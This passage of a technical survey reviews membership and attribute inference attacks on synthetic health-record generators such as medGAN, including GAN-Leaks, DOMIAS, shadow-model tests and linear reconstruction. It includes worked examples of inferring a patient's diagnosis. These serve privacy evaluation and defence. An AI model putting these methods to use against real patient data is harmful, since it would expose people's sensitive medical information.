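A controlled test needs many patients. By Tapre's formula, if the attacker is right about non-members 38% of the time, ruling out an adjusted risk above 5% takes about 5,300 members and as many non-members. By the same formula, a test with 372 of each could rule out only risks above about 19%. The formula assumes one guess per person, while the medGAN test makes many. Tapre develops a commercial product for releasing synthetic data. Choi and colleagues had enough patients for the larger test, with 37,200 in the training set and 9,300 outside it.

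Jayaraman and Evans argue that even general patterns can hurt people, because a release can teach an attacker about the population. They tried to pick out Hispanic people in the Texas-100X dataset. Access to a model trained on the data made little difference to an attacker who already had 5,000 similar records. Of that attacker's top 100 candidates, 60% to 64% were correct with the model and 62% without it. For an attacker with only 50 records, about 24% were correct without the model, 33% with its outputs and 50% with its internal workings. A hospital that publishes synthetic records could likewise help a stranger guess the diagnoses of people who were never its patients. Pilgram and colleagues acknowledge such harms but leave them to a broader ethical review, because a privacy score that penalised them would penalise accurate data.

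### The membership inference test

The second experiment does include non-members. The tester draws $r$ patients from the training set and $r$ from the held-out patients, and the attacker has the complete rows of all $2r$. The attacker compares each row with every artificial record by Hamming distance, the number of columns in which two rows differ. If any artificial record is within a chosen distance, the attacker claims that the patient was in the training set. A distance of 0 requires an exact match.

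Suppose $r = 10$, and that two members and one non-member have an exact match. The attacker makes three claims, two of them correct. Sensitivity here is the share of members found, 2/10 or 20%, and precision is the share of claims that are correct, 2/3 or 67%. The medGAN paper's description of a false positive mistakenly repeats that of a false negative. The false positive here is the non-member whom the attacker wrongly calls a member.

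On MIMIC-III, the attacker found about 10% of the known members at distance 0. Precision was mostly about 50%, but about 80% when the attacker knew fewer than a hundred patients. The number of artificial records again had almost no effect. Choi and colleagues concluded that the attacker's knowledge is basically useless for identifying members, except against a small number of patients.

In a balanced sample, 50% is what guessing gives, since an attacker who calls everyone a member is right about half of them. The more informative comparison is between the two groups. When both have the same size,

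$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{share of members matched}}{\text{share of members matched} + \text{share of non-members matched}}$$

If precision was also 50% at distance 0, about 10% of the patients who were not in medGAN's training data also had a row in its output that exactly matched theirs.

These matches may come from common rows rather than copied patient records. Some MIMIC-III patients have only one code, and a generator that has learned how common high blood pressure is will produce rows that match all patients with that single diagnosis, members and non-members alike. The filtering of repeated rows by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, implies that between 11% and 22% of the patients share their row with someone else. The match rate of 10% is close to the lower figure, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The small effect of the number of artificial records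 also fits, because common rows turn up even in a small sample, whereas a stored copy of one patient's unusual row would appear more often as the sample grew.

Allowing matches at distances above 0 makes the problem worse for short records. A patient with only high blood pressure and an artificial patient with only pneumonia differ in two columns, so they match at distance 2 although they have no diagnosis in common. For a patient with 40 codes, an artificial record within distance 2 would almost certainly be a copy.

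Goncalves and colleagues tested loose matching on eight variables. Even when the generator drew each variable separately, the attacker identified 97% of members, but with a precision of 49.7%, because nearly all non-members matched too. On about 40 variables, the same test exposed a real leak, with a precision of about 90% for one method, as an earlier section reported. The test can therefore detect copying when rows are detailed enough to be rare.

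### The 80% figure

The attack handles each patient separately, so whether Anna's row has a match does not depend on how many other people the attacker looks up. The underlying precision should therefore be the same for 50 patients as for 5,000, and only the random error should differ. Choi and colleagues, however, treat the higher precision for small groups as a real exception. In the simulations in *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data* (El Emam, Mosquera and Fang, 2022), the number of patients in the attack did not affect the results, as long as there were enough for a stable score.

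The 80% precision may well be due to chance, because a test on small groups produces few claims of membership. If a tenth of patients match, a test with 50 members and 50 non-members produces about ten claims, and random guessing gets at least eight of ten right about 5% of the time. With 25 of each, there are about five claims, and guessing gets at least four right 19% of the time. Averaging the results over many small groups would have settled the question.

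The half-and-half mixture in the test is artificial, so neither 50% nor 80% is the chance that a real attacker would be right. El Emam and colleagues show that the share of members in the test should equal the share of the population that is in the training data. Of the patients in MIMIC-III, 80% were in medGAN's training set, so an attacker who knew only that someone was in MIMIC-III could claim membership and be right 80% of the time without any synthetic data. In one of El Emam and colleagues' simulations, which used hospital discharge records, 3.9% of the population was in the training data, so an attack with 80% precision in a balanced test would be right only about 14% of the time.

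The test drew its non-members from the same intensive care file as the members, so it measures only whether an attacker can tell which intensive care patients were in the training data. An attacker trying to learn whether a particular person had ever been in intensive care would start with a group of people who mostly had not. Pilgram and colleagues found that many studies justify the test by describing this second kind of attacker but simulate the first.

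Giving the attacker complete rows may not be the worst case either. In a simulation by Pilgram and colleagues, the estimated membership risk fell on average as the attack used more columns. At distance 0, the attack misses a patient if medGAN reproduces all but one of the 1,071 codes exactly.

### How far the results support "limited risk"

Choi and colleagues call the privacy risk "limited" in their abstract and "very limited" for attribute disclosure in their conclusion. They also write that medGAN does not simply memorise and reproduce its training records, and the membership test supports this. If medGAN had returned its training file, the attacker would have found every member at distance 0, and precision would have been above 80%, because at most 22% of patients share a row with anyone.

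The test could have missed copying on a smaller scale. Suppose it had 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and 100 in each group matched because their rows were common. If medGAN had also copied 1% of its training patients, about nine more members would match. Precision would rise from 50% to 52%, but chance alone moves the difference between the groups by about 13 matches. In the whole training set, 1% is 372 people. Averaging over randomly chosen patients is a poor way to find them, particularly if their records are unusual.

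The omissions were ordinary for 2017. Choi and colleagues noted that relying on experiments was common practice, and as far as Francis and Wagner know, nobody used non-members as a baseline for attribute inference until 2018. The medGAN paper also reports unfavorable results, including the 80% precision and the attack that came closest to 25% sensitivity, and warns that an attacker who already knows a lot about a patient may learn more.

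The medGAN paper gives better evidence on membership than on attributes, because its membership test has a control group and could have detected large-scale copying. Both tests relied on a simple search for the nearest artificial record. Chen and colleagues later had more success against medGAN when it had trained on few patients or when they had its parameters.

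## Inferring who was in the training data

medGAN's own presence test used one simple attack, a search for generated records within a fixed distance of a known patient's row. Researchers have since built stronger attacks and tried them with more access to the generator. How well these attacks work depends mostly on how many patients the generator trained on and on what the hospital released.

### Why members can stand out

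A generator may produce rows close to a training patient's record slightly more often than general patterns among patients would justify. In every epoch, the discriminator is trained on that record and learns to accept similar rows as real. The generator then moves its output towards what the discriminator accepts. A patient of the same hospital whose record is not in the training data has no such influence.

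A simple model helps to show how much this matters. Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel (2023), in *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks*, treat the generator's output as a mixture of fresh draws from the population and copies from the training file:

$$p_G(x) = \beta\, p_R(x) + (1-\beta)\, T(x)$$

Here $p_G(x)$ is how often the generator produces row $x$, $p_R(x)$ is how common the row is in the population, $T(x)$ is its share of the training file, and $\beta$ is the share of the output that the generator has not copied. If the generator copies a tenth of its output from a training file of 64 patients, each patient's row makes up at least one in 640 generated records, and a release of 10,000 contains about 16 copies of it. With 37,200 patients, as in medGAN's privacy tests, the figure is one in 372,000, and fewer than 3% of the patients have a copy in the release. Real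 generators blur what they memorise and do not copy a fixed share, but small training files are dangerous and larger releases leak more for the same reason.

### Four levels of access

In every attack described here, the attacker already holds the patient's complete row and wants to know whether it was in the training data. What else the attacker holds varies. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, which correspond to choices that a hospital makes when it publishes:

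| Access | What the hospital has released | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Generated records only | A file of artificial patients | Search the file for rows close to the patient's |
| Control of the random input | A service that takes a list of random numbers and returns a record | Try different inputs until the output comes close to the patient's row |
| The generator's parameters | For medGAN, the generator and the decoder | Calculate how to change the input to bring the output closer |
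| The discriminator | The complete trained model | Feed in the patient's row and note the score |

Researchers often publish their generators with the code, so the third level of access is not rare. Chen and colleagues consider the fourth unrealistic because developers normally discard the discriminator after training. But a hospital can accidentally give an attacker that access by sharing PyHealth's saved file, which includes the discriminator.

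### LOGAN

Hayes and colleagues published the first membership attack on generative models, LOGAN, in 2019. When the attacker has the discriminator, the attack ranks people's records by the discriminator's score and treats the highest as members of the training data. This works because the discriminator learned to give its training records high scores, and an overfitted one scores them higher than new records from the same population.

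Longer training made membership inference much easier. Olagoke and colleagues summarise LOGAN's results on a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When the attack wrongly flagged 20% of non-members, it caught a little under 40% of members after 100 epochs and almost all of them after 200.

An attacker who has only generated records can train a GAN on them and use its discriminator instead. This discriminator gives high scores to records that resemble the original generator's output, so it may also give high scores to patients whom that generator memorised. The substitute is much weaker. On CIFAR-10 it caught 37% of members at the same 20% false-positive rate, where guessing would have caught 20%.

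### The distance score and its calibration

Chen and colleagues based their attack, GAN-Leaks, on the assumption that a record is more likely to have been in the training data if the generator is more likely to produce it. A GAN provides no formula for that probability, so they use distance as a substitute. Let $R(x \mid G)$ be the record closest to $x$ that the attacker can obtain from generator $G$, and let $L(x, R(x \mid G))$ be the squared distance between the two. A small $L$ suggests that $x$ was in the training data.

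For rows of zeros and ones, this is the Hamming distance that Choi and colleagues used. The main change from their test is that GAN-Leaks ranks everyone by distance instead of applying a fixed cutoff. The AUC summarises the ranking over all possible cutoffs.

How the attacker finds the generated record closest to $x$ depends on their access. An attacker who has only generated records searches through them (Chen and colleagues used 20,000). An attacker who controls the random input adjusts it by trial and error to bring the output closer to $x$. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate the gradient of the distance with respect to the input and follow it, which takes less computing than trial and error and usually finds a closer match.

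Raw distance has a serious weakness, because some records are easy for any generator to match. As in medGAN's presence test, a patient whose only code is high blood pressure will match some generated record, member or not. A patient with 40 assorted codes will be far from every generated record even if the generator has partly memorised that patient. To correct for this, the attacker trains a reference generator $G_r$ on other patients from a similar population and subtracts the distance it gives from the distance that the hospital's generator $G_v$ gives:

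$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = L(x, R(x \mid G_v)) - L(x, R(x \mid G_r))$$

These distances are invented:

| Invented patient | Distance to hospital's generator | Distance to reference generator | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member with 40 codes | 9 | 15 | −6 |
| Non-member with 40 codes | 14 | 15 | −1 |
| Non-member with one code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raw distance ranks the non-member with one code as the most likely member. The calibrated score ranks the real member first, because only that patient's record is much closer to the output of the hospital's generator than to the output of a generator trained without it.

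Chen and colleagues also derive the calibrated score from Bayes' rule. They show that in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the probability of membership is approximately the sigmoid of $-L_{\text{cal}}$. The derivation assumes, among other things, that one reference generator can represent all possible generators trained without the patient.

### Results against medGAN

Chen and colleagues trained medGAN on MIMIC-III after removing repeated rows, and varied the number of training patients from 64 to 8,192. The table gives the AUC of each attack, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They did not test attacks on medical records in which the attacker controls the generator's random input.

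| Training patients | LOGAN, records only | GAN-Leaks, records only | GAN-Leaks, records only, calibrated | GAN-Leaks, parameters | GAN-Leaks, parameters, calibrated | LOGAN, discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 512 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
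| 1,024 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 2,048 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 8,192 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

An attacker who has only the generated records does very well against a medGAN trained on 64 patients, but hardly better than guessing against one trained on 2,048 or more. Choi and colleagues trained on about 37,200 patients for their privacy tests, more than four times the largest training set in these attacks, so the records-only results agree with the roughly 50% precision in their presence test.

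Releasing medGAN's parameters helps an attacker about as much as training it on a quarter as many patients. The calibrated attack had an AUC of 0.65 with the parameters of a medGAN trained on 1,024 patients, and 0.63 with only the synthetic records from one trained on 256. Access to the discriminator leaks far more, with an AUC still at 0.73 for 8,192 patients. The table doesn't show how many patients would bring it down to chance.

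Calibration helped most when the attacker had only synthetic records. Chen and colleagues write that it improved every attack, but it made the attack slightly worse when the attacker had the parameters of a medGAN trained on 64 or 128 patients.

medGAN leaked less than the other generator in the same experiment, a GAN with the Wasserstein loss and gradient penalty (WGAN-GP). At 1,024 patients, the calibrated records-only attack had an AUC of 0.89 against WGAN-GP and 0.55 against medGAN. At 8,192 the two were close, at 0.56 and 0.51, but WGAN-GP's discriminator still identified members almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98.

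Size may explain part of the difference. This WGAN-GP's generator had more than 1.3 million weights, while medGAN's generator and decoder have about 171,000 between them, so WGAN-GP had far more capacity to memorise. The result matters when choosing a successor because EMR-WGAN, which had the highest average risk in Yan and colleagues' benchmark, uses much the same approach as this WGAN-GP.

An AUC near 0.5 can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack identifies 2% of members with certainty and can only guess about everyone else. Its AUC is

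$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.51$$

which is the figure for medGAN's records at 8,192 patients. The attack would expose 164 people. Olagoke and colleagues therefore treat the AUC as less important than the share of members an attack catches while wrongly accusing very few non-members, for instance one in a thousand. Chen and colleagues report only the AUC, so their results show that medGAN's records do not betray the typical patient, and leave open whether they betray a few.

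### DOMIAS and the reference population

GAN-Leaks subtracts two distances to correct for how common a record is. van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, make the correction directly. Their attack, DOMIAS, scores each patient by the ratio

$$\frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

The attacker estimates $p_G$ from the released records and $p_R$ from a reference dataset of other people from the same population. A high ratio $p_G/p_R$ means that the generator produces records like the one being tested more often than they occur in the population.

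The mixture model shows why the ratio is the right quantity. Dividing its formula by $p_R(x)$ gives

$$\frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)} = \beta + (1-\beta)\,\frac{T(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

If a person's row is not in the training file, the second term is zero and the ratio is $\beta$. The ratio is larger for every member. Olagoke and colleagues prove that, in this model, no attack with the same false positive rate can identify more members than one that ranks people by this ratio.

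In an example with 1,000 training patients and $\beta = 0.9$, one person in a hundred has high blood pressure and no other code, so about ten members share that row. The generator returns it in about 1% of its records, and the ratio is 1. Another member has a combination of diagnoses that occurs once in ten million people. The generator returns this row in about one record in 10,000, almost entirely through copying, and the ratio is about 1,000. A score based only on how often the generator produces a row would rank the common row a hundred times higher, although its appearance is no evidence of membership.

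The ratio also stays the same if the attacker rescales a measurement, for example by taking its logarithm, whereas rescaling can change a record's classification from "member" to "non-member" when the score is based on $p_G$ alone.

van Breugel and colleagues tested DOMIAS on a private dataset of 40,300 heart failure patients with 35 features, 25 of them binary. The generator was TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tables. Half of the people in the test were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Among the 20% of people whom each attack ranked highest, DOMIAS was right about 86% of the time, the uncalibrated GAN-Leaks score about 75% and the calibrated version 57%. Calibration thus made GAN-Leaks worse here, in contrast to most of the medGAN results.

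DOMIAS was also more accurate on a small, distinct group of patients who took a particular kind of blood pressure drug than on patients in general. Most of the older attacks did worse on that group, so using them would have made its members look safer than average.

In further experiments with housing data, most of the gain came from the reference dataset and a smaller part from using a neural network to estimate the two frequencies. With little data, a simpler estimator worked better. Every attack also grew stronger as more records were released. In medGAN's own tests, the number of released records made almost no difference, perhaps because the attack was too weak to benefit.

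A hospital cannot assume that attackers lack reference data. van Breugel and colleagues trained a generator only on diabetic patients, then mixed more and more people without diabetes into the attacker's reference data. The DOMIAS attack became less accurate, but it still did better than an attack without reference data when the reference and training data differed by a small or moderate amount. In the housing experiments, even knowing the mean and standard deviation of a single variable helped the attack.

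These results do not transfer directly to medGAN. The heart failure data had 35 columns, while medGAN's MIMIC-III file had 1,071, and estimating how common a row is becomes much harder as the number of columns grows. When van Breugel and colleagues attacked a generator of face images, they first compressed each image to 128 numbers. About 66% of the 2% of images that DOMIAS ranked highest were members, a clear leak but a smaller one than on the heart failure data. They also found that the AUC of every attack fell almost to 0.5 when the generator had trained on many records.

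### Attacks designed for health records

In 2022, Zhang, Yan and Malin studied membership inference for a hospital that wants to assess its risk before releasing data. Their attack requires no knowledge of how the generator works. It uses contrastive learning to train a network that turns each record into a list of numbers, placing two altered versions of the same record close together and different records far apart. The attacker then measures distances between these lists instead of between the original rows. Two patients with different codes for much the same illness could therefore count as similar, even though their rows differ in several columns.

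Fully synthetic records, which a model such as medGAN generates from scratch, were only marginally vulnerable to membership inference, but partially synthetic records, in which a model replaces only some of a real patient's values, were vulnerable at a very high rate. *Synthetic Data Simulation for Privacy-preserving Medical Data Sharing*, a Vanderbilt dissertation that covers both kinds, also found fully synthetic records resistant. It used records from Vanderbilt and from All of Us, a large American research programme.

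A builder needs to check whether a generator's output is fully or partially synthetic. PromptEHR's original code, for example, copies real patients' diagnosis codes, so its output is in effect partially synthetic, however its developers describe it.

van Breugel and colleagues point out a limit of the contrastive approach. Its designer has to know which changes leave a record's meaning intact. For a photograph this is easy, since a cropped picture of a face still shows the same face. For a table of diagnoses, it is much less clear which codes one can remove without describing a different patient.

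### Near-chance results in 2026

In several 2026 studies, attacks on clinical generators revealed almost nothing about who was in the training data. Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough of these, *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*. They trained four generators on intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV: a GAN called GHOSTS, the autoregressive model HALO, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model. The data were nine series of 288 time points each, such as heart rate and blood glucose, and a few fixed attributes such as age and sex. They generated 20,000 artificial stays with each model and attacked them with versions of GAN-Leaks, LOGAN and DOMIAS, and with an attack that counts the generated records near a patient's own.

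No attack did better than guessing once a generator had trained on more than 500 stays. Below that number, several attacks worked, and the diffusion model was the easiest to attack. Reference data from the eICU database, which covers other American hospitals, worked about as well as reference data from the same hospital. Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that synthetic clinical data can count as anonymous under conditions a hospital can check.

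They also tested the attacks themselves, which few studies do, by giving each attack the generator's real training data instead of generated records. This is the worst possible leak, but a LOGAN classifier and the DOMIAS version with a neural density estimator still failed when there were more than 250 stays. The calibrated GAN-Leaks attack fell to chance at 16,000. Near-chance results from these attacks at those sizes are therefore no evidence of safety, since the attacks fail even on the real records.

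The remaining attacks did better than chance on the real training data, so their failure against the generators is evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence against smaller leaks, because two of these attacks weakened sharply when given only 80% of the training data. Zhumagambetov and colleagues also left out attacks that use the generator's parameters, reasoning that a hospital can easily avoid releasing them, and they attacked the time series and the fixed attributes separately.

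The threshold of 500 does not hold for diagnosis codes. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the calibrated records-only attack on WGAN-GP still had an AUC of 0.84 at 2,048 patients and 0.67 at 4,096. Zhumagambetov and colleagues warn that their figure may change with other datasets and that better attacks will probably reduce the margin of safety.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, trained a variational autoencoder and CTGAN, a GAN for tables, on 20 features of 5,831 people from rural Korea. For their membership attack, they trained a classifier on the synthetic records to predict a disease, such as diabetes or stroke, and used its confidence about a real person to guess whether that person was in the generator's training data. The attack's AUCs were between 0.496 and 0.502, but it did not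 search the synthetic records themselves.

A copied record could influence such a classifier only slightly. Most of these classifiers also predicted poorly. Those trained on the autoencoder's records had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.55 for diabetes, high blood lipids and high blood pressure, so their confidence carried little information of any kind. An attacker who has the synthetic file would have no reason to go through a classifier instead of examining the file directly.

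The same study also ran a more direct test, measuring the distance from each real person to the nearest synthetic record. For CTGAN, the median distance was about 0.13 both for people in the training data and for people outside it. This is good evidence that the generator did not copy most of its training data. Kim and colleagues used the 99th percentile of the distances to represent the most exposed people, but that percentile describes the people farthest from any synthetic record. Any people the generator copied would be near the 1st percentile, which the study does not report. A generator could have copied 1% of its training records exactly without noticeably changing the published figures.

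Small datasets are also harder to test, because attacks such as DOMIAS need reference records that the generator did not train on. *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, which tests generators of gene-activity data, ran DOMIAS, a LOGAN classifier and calibrated GAN-Leaks only on its larger dataset, because its breast cancer dataset was too small to spare a reference set. Evaluators may therefore have to drop some of the strongest attacks when a dataset is small, which is when a generator is most likely to leak.

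### Choices that lower the risk

The number of training patients affects the risk of membership inference more than almost anything else a hospital can control. Li and colleagues' attack on EHR-M-GAN became more accurate when the generator trained on a smaller share of the patients. Chen and colleagues warn that membership privacy is very likely at risk with fewer than 10,000 records, but no single threshold suits every generator and dataset. In their own experiments, attacks on medGAN's records performed close to chance well below that number, while WGAN-GP still leaked at 4,096.

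Yan and colleagues found that training separate generators for patients with and without an outcome produced better data, but splitting the data also leaves each generator with fewer training records. Vanderbilt's training set had only 541 patients who were admitted to hospital. A training set of only those patients would be in the size range where the calibrated records-only attack scored 0.58 against medGAN and 0.94 against WGAN-GP. Training one generator on all patients, with the outcome as a column, avoids this reduction in training set size.

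A builder can also stop training earlier. Both LOGAN's discriminator and DOMIAS became more effective as the generator trained for longer, so medGAN's fixed 1,000 epochs are a poor default for a small file. To find a stopping point, the builder sets some patients aside before training and, at intervals, calculates

$$\text{gap} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \,\in\, \text{held-out}} \min_{s} d(x,s) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x \,\in\, \text{training}} \min_{s} d(x,s)$$

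where $s$ runs over the generated records and $d$ is a distance. The gap stays near zero while generated records are equally close to both groups, and grows when they move towards the training patients. Zhumagambetov and colleagues used a measure of this kind and found it a good guide to which generators their attacks could break. It is an average, so it can miss a few copied patients, and some attacks work without overfitting.

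When a file has one row per hospital stay, the held-out group must still consist of different people from the training data. Suppose a hospital puts one of a patient's stays in the training data and another in the held-out group. A generator that memorised the first stay would also come close to the second, so the hospital would underestimate how much closer the synthetic records are to the training data than to the held-out group. In experiments with photographs, Chen and colleagues found generators easier to attack when the training data contained every picture of the chosen people instead of a random selection of pictures.

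The easiest thing for the hospital to change is what it releases. Van Breugel and colleagues advise publishing only the synthetic data, which is enough for most research, and no more records than the research needs. The hospital should keep the parameters private and delete the discriminator and the encoder from any saved file it shares. It should also be cautious about offering an online service that lets users supply the generator's random input. On face images, that access raised the calibrated attack's AUC against WGAN-GP from 0.54 to 0.63.

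Before release, the hospital can run attacks at every level of access, because it has the model's parameters and discriminator. It can check each attack by giving it the real training data, as Zhumagambetov and colleagues did, and discard any that fail. For the rest, it should report how many members they identify at a very low false positive rate, alongside the AUC. van Breugel and colleagues caution against using even DOMIAS to certify privacy.

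## Patients with unusual records

The attack results on medGAN in the previous section are averages over all the patients in a test. A hospital also needs to know how well the attacks work on the few patients whose records resemble nobody else's.

### What an average hides

As the previous section showed, an attack can identify 2% of members with certainty and still have an AUC of only 0.51. If it identifies 1% with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest, the AUC is $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505$. With 9,300 members and 9,300 non-members, chance alone typically moves the AUC by about 0.004, so a tester would probably miss the leak.

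The leak becomes visible when the tester counts only confident identifications, using the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. The tester sets the attack's cutoff so that it wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members, about nine people. The attack then flags about 102 members, made up of the 93 exposed members in the sample and about nine others by chance. That is a true positive rate of 1.1%, eleven times the rate from guessing, which would flag only about nine members.

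Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use two hypothetical attacks to argue against judging attacks by their average accuracy. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right about each user with a probability of 50.05%. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker, because it is certain about some users.

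Averages can also exaggerate a danger. Carlini and colleagues examined a simple attack that guesses whether a photograph was in a classifier's training data, assuming that the classifier makes smaller errors on photographs it was trained on. The attack was right 60% of the time overall because it could identify photographs that were not in the training data. Among the 1% of photographs it rated most likely to be in the training data, it was right only 48% of the time.

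*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the true positive rate at a low false positive rate as the main standard for audits. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) criticizes this measure for ignoring how rare members usually are, a problem that El Emam and colleagues also raised about balanced tests. In the example with 93 exposed members, an accusation is right 92% of the time because half of the people tested are members. If only one in a hundred were, it would be right 10% of the time. Carlini and colleagues consider it an advantage that the measure leaves out the share of members, since testers often don't know it. A hospital knows how many patients it trained on and can estimate how many people an attacker would have to consider, so it can report both figures.

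### A test on chosen patients

Stadler and colleagues measured how well synthetic data protect particular people. They tested three generators without a formal privacy guarantee, but not medGAN. IndHist draws each column separately at the frequencies found in the real data, like Choi and colleagues' independent sampling baseline. BayNet is a Bayesian network, which draws each value with probabilities that depend on another column. CTGAN is a GAN for tables.

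Their medical data was 50,000 records from a 2013 Texas file of hospital discharges. Each record had 18 attributes, such as race, length of stay and total charges, so the data formed an ordinary table rather than code vectors. They also used Adult, a census extract covering 45,222 people. From each dataset they picked five people at random and five outliers with a rare category or an extreme number. Three of the Texas outliers had very high charges, and two had an unusually high severity of illness and risk of death.

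The test for one target has three steps, which the tester repeats many times.

1. Draw 999 records at random and toss a coin. On heads, add the target's record. On tails, add another person's.
2. Train a generator on the 1,000 records and publish 1,000 synthetic ones.
3. Give the synthetic file to an attacker, who guesses whether the target's record was in the training data.

The attacker first trains shadow models, which are copies of the generator, on random samples from 10,000 reference records of the same population. Some samples include the target's record and others don't. The attacker then uses the shadow models' synthetic files to train a classifier that predicts whether a file's generator was trained on the target's record. The classifier uses summaries of the whole file, such as means and variances, the frequency of each value, or the correlations between columns, so the attack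 can work even if no synthetic record is close to the target's. In a file of 1,000 patients, one bill of $4 million raises the mean by about $4,000, and a generator may reproduce that shift.

Stadler and colleagues express the result as privacy gain:

$$PG = 1 - \left(P[\text{attacker says "in"} \mid \text{target in}] - P[\text{attacker says "in"} \mid \text{target out}]\right)$$

If an attacker says "in" 90% of the time when the target's record is in the real data, and 20% of the time when it is not, the gain is 0.3. A gain of 1 means that the synthetic file does not help the attacker, and a gain of 0 means that it protects the target no better than publishing the real records would.

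The randomly chosen people had gains close to 1. Four of the five Texas outliers had an average gain below 0.8 against the attack on simple statistics. When CTGAN produced the data, three of them had gains below 0.3, including one under 0.005. IndHist protected the same three better, with gains of up to 0.77.

IndHist, a simple generator, was not reliably safe either. On the census data, its lowest privacy gain was 0.64 when the attacker used simple statistics but less than 0.32 when the attacker used correlations, and a different person was most exposed in the second case. Stadler and colleagues conclude that a data holder cannot predict how much protection the synthetic data will give, because it would have to know which features an attacker will use and which of them the generator preserved.

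In a table of diagnosis codes, the equivalent of an extreme bill is a code that only one patient has. Suppose a hospital uses independent sampling on 1,000 patients and publishes 1,000 records. If that patient is in the data, the code will appear at least once with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$, and otherwise it will never appear. The privacy gain is 0.37, although the generator has stored nothing about how the patient's diagnoses combine. Dropping rare codes, as Yan and colleagues did, prevents this leak.

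The same kind of trace exposed patients in the output of two generators that were supposed to have differential privacy, PrivBayes and PATE-GAN. Stadler and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, which implies a gain of at least 0.89, but two of the five Texas outliers had gains below 0.1. The published code read the range of each numerical column and the list of categories from the patient records, outside the steps that the guarantee covers. Once Stadler and colleagues supplied this information from elsewhere, most gains met the bound. People building generators for code vectors can make the same mistake by taking the list of columns, or the highest count, from the training data.

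### The comparison with older anonymisation, and a reply

Stadler and colleagues also tried a traditional procedure modelled on one from NHS England, the English health service. It groups categories, deletes rows with rare ones, caps numbers at the 95th percentile and enforces *k*-anonymity with *k* = 10. With this procedure, two Texas outliers had gains of at least 0.8, and the other three had gains of 0.3 or less against at least one attack. BayNet raised the gains of those three to at least 0.48 against the attack on simple statistics, but lowered one outlier's gain against the correlation attack from 1.0 to 0.62.

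Anonymised and synthetic records were both less useful than real ones for training a classifier to predict patients' risk of death. The classifier was right 72.2% of the time when trained on real records, 70.5% on anonymised records and 68.0% on synthetic records from BayNet. Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data offer no better balance between privacy and usefulness than older methods, and that the balance is less predictable.

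Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, examined the code and disputed much of this. Their main objection is that the files without the target were random samples of 1,000 records that contained no outliers, so the attacker's classifier only had to detect whether a file held any extreme record. When they put a different outlier into those files, the attacker often mistook it for the target, and the privacy gain rose markedly.

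This is a serious objection to reading the low gains as the chance that an attacker could name someone. If several people in the region have the disease, the rare code's appearance proves little. But the modified test always adds a second outlier, and Sarmin and colleagues acknowledge that this is no more representative than never adding one. The risk to a real outlier depends on how many similar people could have been in the data, and the rarest patients may have no one similar to them.

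Sarmin and colleagues also attribute the apparent breach of differential privacy to the mismatch between samples with and without an outlier. This explanation is less convincing because the definition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, however unusual, so a sound implementation should have hidden the outlier. The improvement after the repair also supports Stadler and colleagues' explanation.

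The third objection is that the older procedure capped extreme values while the generators received them uncapped. Sarmin and colleagues capped them for every method and found that synthetic data gave a better balance of privacy and utility than *k*-anonymity. But for generators without a formal guarantee, the attacker's success sometimes followed no clear pattern as the settings changed. This agrees with Stadler and colleagues, and it is the finding that matters most for medGAN, which has no such guarantee.

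### Reconstructing a hidden column

The shadow-model test found little risk for people chosen at random. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, 2023) describes an attack that does work against them, because a useful synthetic file has to reproduce the statistics of the real one.

In this invented example, the attacker knows every column for three patients except HIV:

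| | Heart failure | Kidney failure | Diabetes | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 0 | $a$ |
| Patient 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $b$ |
| Patient 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $c$ |

In the synthetic file, 52% of patients with heart failure have HIV, as do 47% of those with kidney failure and 3% of those with diabetes. Each real group has two patients, so multiplying by two gives

$$a + b \approx 1.04, \qquad a + c \approx 0.94, \qquad b + c \approx 0.06$$

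Adding the equations for heart failure and kidney failure and subtracting the one for diabetes gives $2a \approx 1.92$. So $a$ is about 0.96, and the attacker concludes that Anna has HIV.

A real file yields thousands of such equations, which contradict each other slightly because the synthetic rates are inexact. The attacker therefore looks for the values that fit them best overall:

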